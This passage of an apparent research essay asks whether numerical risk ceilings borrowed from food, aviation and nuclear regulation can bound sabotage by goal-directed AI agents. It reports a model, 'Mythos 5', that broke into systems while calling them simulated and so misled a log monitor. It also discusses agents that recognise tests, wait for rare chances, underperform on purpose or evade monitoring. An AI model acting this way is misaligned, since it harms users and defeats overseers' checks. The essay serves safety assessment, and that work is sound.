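### Rates measured in deployment

A developer could instead skip the tests and count failures in real use, where the inputs have the right proportions by definition. This is the best evidence available for common, mild failures, but it comes too late for rare, severe ones, because the count takes millions of runs and every failure among them does real damage.

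Failures also have to be noticed before they can be counted. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the break-ins. When Anthropic tested its internal log monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the statement in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. If a monitor catches one failure in 20 and the developer counts only what it catches, a true rate of one in 50,000 will be measured as one in a million.

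Past deployment is a reference class too. Suppose an agent is waiting for a chance that comes up once in ten million tasks, such as access to every customer's backups at once. Three million tasks in real use would include no such chance about 74 per cent of the time, leaving the agent with a clean record. If the developer then gives the agent wider access, the chance may come up every day, and the old record will be weak evidence of how the agent will behave.

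### Reading recognition inside the model

The third reply is that, although the model will recognise most tests, testers can look for the ones it did not. If they could tell from the model's internal activity whether it took a run for real, they could calculate a failure rate for those runs alone. If the model took 20,000 of a million clean tests for real, its failure rate in such situations would be below about one in 6,700. That bound is much weaker than the one a million clean tests would seem to give, but it applies to the situations that matter.

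Internal evidence can reveal influences on a model's choices that its written reasoning may leave out. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool described the environment as real, though the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. Anthropic treats this as a weak hint, because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

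An unreliable tool can seriously mislead testers. Suppose a policy recognises all of a million tests and behaves perfectly in them, and the tool wrongly labels 1 per cent as "taken for real". The testers would have 10,000 clean runs that seem to come from the right population, and would conclude that the policy's failure rate when it believes the stakes are real is below one in 3,300. They would actually have no evidence about that rate. To guard against this, testers could train a model to recognise tests, measure how often the tool is wrong about that model, and discount their figures accordingly. This assumes that the tool makes the same mistakes on the model they want to release, which is another judgement about what belongs in the same class.

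## Can a numerical risk target apply to a goal-directed policy?

A risk target is an upper limit on the probability or frequency of harm, and someone has to show that a system stays below it. Regulators already set such limits for food, reactors and aircraft, and someone could reuse one of those figures for AI agents. But a target, like a measured rate, covers particular events over a particular exposure, and the people who chose the existing figures were not thinking of deliberate acts.

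### Where one in a million and one in a billion come from

The figure of one in a million began as a limit on cancer risk. Mantel and Bryan (1961) defined the "virtual safety" of a carcinogen as a risk of one in 100 million, established with 99 per cent statistical assurance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later used their calculation to decide how sensitive laboratory tests for residues in food must be, but loosened the limit to one in a million. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a test had to detect any residue that would give people that lifetime risk of cancer under very conservative assumptions.

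The FDA's one-in-a-million cancer limit applies to exposure over a person's whole life. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes on the agency's decisions, quotes its 1977 comparison with the average risk of dying in a car accident, which was about one in 4,000 a year. Over 70 years that comes to nearly 2 per cent, more than 17,000 times the cancer limit. British nuclear regulators also use one in a million, but per plant per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that these regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as broadly acceptable below that figure and unacceptable above one in 10,000.

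Kelly, in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, objects that the one-in-a-million limit has "no scientific or regulatory basis". Any limit on tolerable risk is partly a choice, so a limit can be arbitrary and still be usable, but it needs a unit, such as per lifetime or per task. One in a million per lifetime allows about 300 cancers among 300 million people over about 70 years. One in a million per task allows 1,000 acts of sabotage by an agent that completes a billion tasks, and a popular agent might complete that many in a day.

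Aviation's one in a billion per flight hour came from dividing up an accident rate. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10 per cent of those to the aircraft's own systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

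0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000000001

The FAA defines the resulting number as a frequency, which is the number of times analysts expect the failure to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that frequency a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

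The FAA provides these numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Its definition of an external event covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews and mechanics. It therefore provides a number for a hydraulic pump but not for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, who are the parts of the system that most clearly act on goals.

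### Failures that get rigour instead of a number

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, divides failures into two classes, whose definitions Ladkin (2018) quotes in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, and engineers can predict its rate with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the system removes it. According to the standard, such failures "cannot be accurately predicted". Every other failure counts as systematic, including all software faults.

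Model B, the agent that destroys the backups whenever the files mention its replacement, fits the second definition almost exactly. The same cause produces the same failure every time, and a tester can induce it by planting a line about a replacement. Model A fits neither class well. Its failures depend on the decoder's random draws and have a stable rate, but they would count as systematic under the standard because no hardware degrades. Ladkin explains that "random" in the standard just means that the equipment breaks. For an AI agent, then, the two classes do not separate failures that have a measurable rate from those that don't.

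Engineers deal with systematic failures mainly by developing systems rigorously. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect of a fault, the more rigorous the work must be. The FAA takes this approach because nobody can test every state of a complex system. DO-178C, the main rulebook for aviation software, grades programs by level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the rulebook's warning that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

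IEC 61508 allows more use of numbers. It recommends statistical testing, and an advisory annex lists how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each of the standard's grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels. For the top level, the figure is 3 billion hours at 95 per cent confidence, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

Daniels and Tudor reject such calculations because the calculations assume that the chance of failure is the same on every run. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also mention triggers planted by a malicious programmer, which might stay inactive for years. Littlewood's point that nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive answers this objection for inputs that keep arriving in the same proportions,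 but the program's failure-free record did not include a leap day.

Development assurance is also hard to apply to a trained model. It relies on engineers checking each piece of a program against written requirements. An AI developer chooses the training data and the rewards, but the billions of weights that training produces do not correspond to requirements an inspector could read.

### How much testing a target takes

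In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. One failure would still give only a rough estimate, and they thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten units.

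Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a model each time it misbehaves would have the same problem, since each remaining bad behaviour is rarer than the last one found.

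Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through degrees of belief. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours | t₀ hours without failure) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving another million. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion. The alternative is a strong prior belief, which they say must have a scientific foundation. They still do not consider extreme targets meaningless, since there is good reason to want them for a large fleet. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Across 10,000 copies, each of those faults would cause an error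 about twice a year.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can copy an agent cheaply. If a task takes an hour, 100,000 copies could complete the three million clean runs needed for a target of one in a million in 30 hours. A target of one in a billion would take about 3.4 years. The number of runs is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a one-in-a-million target per task. But Littlewood and Strigini also require the test cases to be statistically representative of real use. If the agent can recognise tests, the test cases may not meet that condition, however many copies the developer runs.

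### Defending against an attack without estimating its frequency

Nuclear regulators estimate how often reactors will have accidents, but they treat sabotage differently. The US rule on protecting nuclear plants, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat but gives no frequency for such attacks. The attackers have military training, automatic weapons and explosives, and are willing to die. They may arrive in several groups, drive a vehicle bomb or attack through computers. They may also have an accomplice inside who disables alarms or passes on information.

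The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this description a design basis threat. Plants must defend against it "with high assurance", and the NRC reviews it as threats change. The numerical safety goals for reactor accidents explicitly exclude sabotage, and a later NRC paper repeats this exclusion.

A citizens' group challenged this separation in court, arguing that the NRC should have assessed the risk of sabotage when licensing a plant. The commission replied that estimating that risk was beyond the state of the art. The Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, ruled partly for the group, finding that the NRC had given too little consideration to design changes that could limit severe accidents. But the court sided with the commission on sabotage, accepting that risk assessment offered no meaningful basis for measuring the danger, according to ELR's summary of the case, *Limerick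 Ecology Action v. NRC*.

An AI agent with legitimate access resembles the accomplice inside the plant. For the file-keeping job, a regulator could define the threat as an agent that is trying to destroy the backups, has its normal permissions and details of how the monitoring works, exchanges information with its other copies, and can wait for a good moment. The developer would then have to show that the defences stop such an agent. Developers could test this by instructing the model to attack in a sealed copy of the system, and by having people or other models attack too, in case the model deliberately underperforms.

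This avoids having to guess how likely the agent is to want the backups gone. Because the specified agent looks for weak points before acting, the approach also partly addresses the problem of attackers who respond to defences. However, the result depends on how well the threat is specified, and a description written for last year's models could leave out something that this year's can do.

### Proposals for AI thresholds

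Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a company might set a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

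Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded in principle than capability thresholds, because a capability is only a stand-in for harm. Risk thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But risk is hard to estimate, a firm threshold could encourage artificially low estimates, and somebody still has to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mostly indirectly. A company would choose an acceptable risk, model the steps from a capability to the harm, work out which capability would push the risk over the limit, and require safeguards at that point. In their view, the risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them unless the estimates become more reliable.

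Their main examples concern people who misuse a model, and in 2024 they described AI systems evading human control as a more speculative concern. For an agent acting on its own goals, the first modelled step would be the agent's choice, which is the hardest step to estimate.

The AI Act requires measures against systemic risk to take account of both severity and probability. Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does so. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law on frontier AI. The systemic risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions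 of dollars in damage. A probability of "severe harm" would therefore refer to different events in the two documents.

OpenAI does not publish a matching ceiling on probability. It says it estimates the probability of harm, but it sorts models into tiers by what they can do and decides by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For loss of control, the second tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, which let it act cautiously on a belief without stating a number. Anthropic also grades overall risk in words, such as "low".

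Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that company claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and would prefer that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence. A numerical ceiling would make the claims precise, but they would be no easier to check without a settled method of measurement.

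In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers' safety arguments from the standpoint of older industries. They compare the laboratories' capability levels to safety integrity levels, but point out that industry standards usually support the latter. Most safety arguments about misalignment are qualitative, and Feakins et al. expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They also object that developers often argue a system is safe because no problem had been found at release. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because the test flights didn't crash.

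### Rewriting "below one in a million"

The original claim was that an agent will sabotage a task with probability below one in a million. It does not specify the event, the unit of exposure, the inputs, the settings or anyone's confidence. Filling in those details for the file-keeping agent produces a different claim for each source of uncertainty:

| | Sampling randomness | Input uncertainty | Uncertainty about dispositions |
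|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The run destroys the backups | The run destroys the backups | The agent destroys backups to serve a goal, at least once |
| Unit of exposure | One run with a fresh seed | One task, run once | One trained model, over six months of use |
| Inputs | One recorded task, with identical files each time | Tasks drawn at random from those customers sent in November | Every situation the agent meets in those six months |
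| Settings | Stated weights, prompt and tools, at temperature 1 | The same, at the temperature customers use | The same, with no retraining or new tools |
| Claim | The chance is below one in a million | The share is below one in a million | The assessors' degree of belief is below one in a million |
| Confidence | 95 per cent | 95 per cent | Already in the number |

Three million clean replays of the recorded task, or fewer with importance sampling, would be enough evidence for the claim about sampling. That evidence would cover only that task.

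To test the claim about inputs, the developer could draw three million of November's tasks and run each once on a copy of the customer's files. If the detector catches only 90 per cent of failures, the test needs about 3.3 million tasks. Applying the result to December also requires an argument that December's tasks will be similar, and that argument can fail, as it does for the program with the leap-day fault. If the agent can distinguish the copies from real files, the runs are weak evidence even about November.

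The claim about dispositions also needs a prior belief, which could rest on the record of earlier models, searches for planted dispositions, and arguments that the agent cannot commit the act or cannot hide its intentions. The assessors' estimate, which was still 0.34 per cent after a million clean tests, would be 3,400 times this target.

Assessors can also combine the claims by stating how confident they are in a rate, which is the probability-of-frequency format. "We are 90 per cent confident that the agent destroys backups on fewer than one in a million of next month's tasks" is a complete claim once they add the settings. It is much easier to defend than the claim about dispositions, because it explicitly allows a 10 per cent chance that the rate is higher. Mantel and Bryan's original target already included both a rate and a confidence level.

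### Targets that can still work

A ceiling on the rate of a defined outcome can apply to a goal-directed policy, because a policy with goals still has such a rate. Mythos 5 failed in nine of 43 runs at UK AISI, which is more than enough to reject a ceiling of one in a million for that kind of exercise, whatever the model's reasons were. But a clean record supports the ceiling only in situations where the policy would behave as it did in the tests. Such ceilings are therefore most useful for slips and common harms. They can also serve as a requirement that a dangerous policy may fail, though meeting it does not by itself show that a policy is safe.

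An unconditional limit on deliberate catastrophe, such as one act in a billion tasks, is meaningful, but no developer can currently show that a capable agent meets it. If regulators enforced it anyway, developers would have a reason to choose whichever estimation method gave the lowest number. The limit can still help a regulator decide how strong the safeguards should be, which is the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

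An upper limit on how often an attempt succeeds is easier to test. Suppose 3,000 staged attacks by the specified agent all fail. If the attacks are independent and representative, the success rate is below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If the assessors also think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent would attack at all, the upper limit on the chance of a successful attack is about one in 100,000. The success rate has to be measured for a whole campaign, because an agent that can make 100 independent attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance, succeeds at least once about 10 per cent of the time.

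The FAA's rules for aircraft also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that engineers can't show to be independent. By that standard, 10,000 copies of one policy would count as one component, since they share whatever dispositions the weights contain. A monitor built from the same weights would be part of that component too. If a regulator adopted this rule for AI, a developer would have to show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic if every copy turned against its user at once, even if the estimated probability of that were one in a billion.

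A ceiling on degrees of belief can work at modest levels. For example, a regulator could require extra safeguards whenever independent assessors put the chance of a hidden harmful disposition above 1 per cent, and could score those assessors on models with planted dispositions. The regulator would weigh the assessors' figure alongside other considerations, since they might all share a blind spot.

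Staged attacks become less informative as agents improve. If an agent can devise attacks that neither its testers nor their other models can think of, the testers can no longer infer from their own failed attacks what the agent couldn't do. OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control. For a model like that, the developer would have to rely on permissions that make it physically impossible for the agent to destroy the backups, or not use it for the job.
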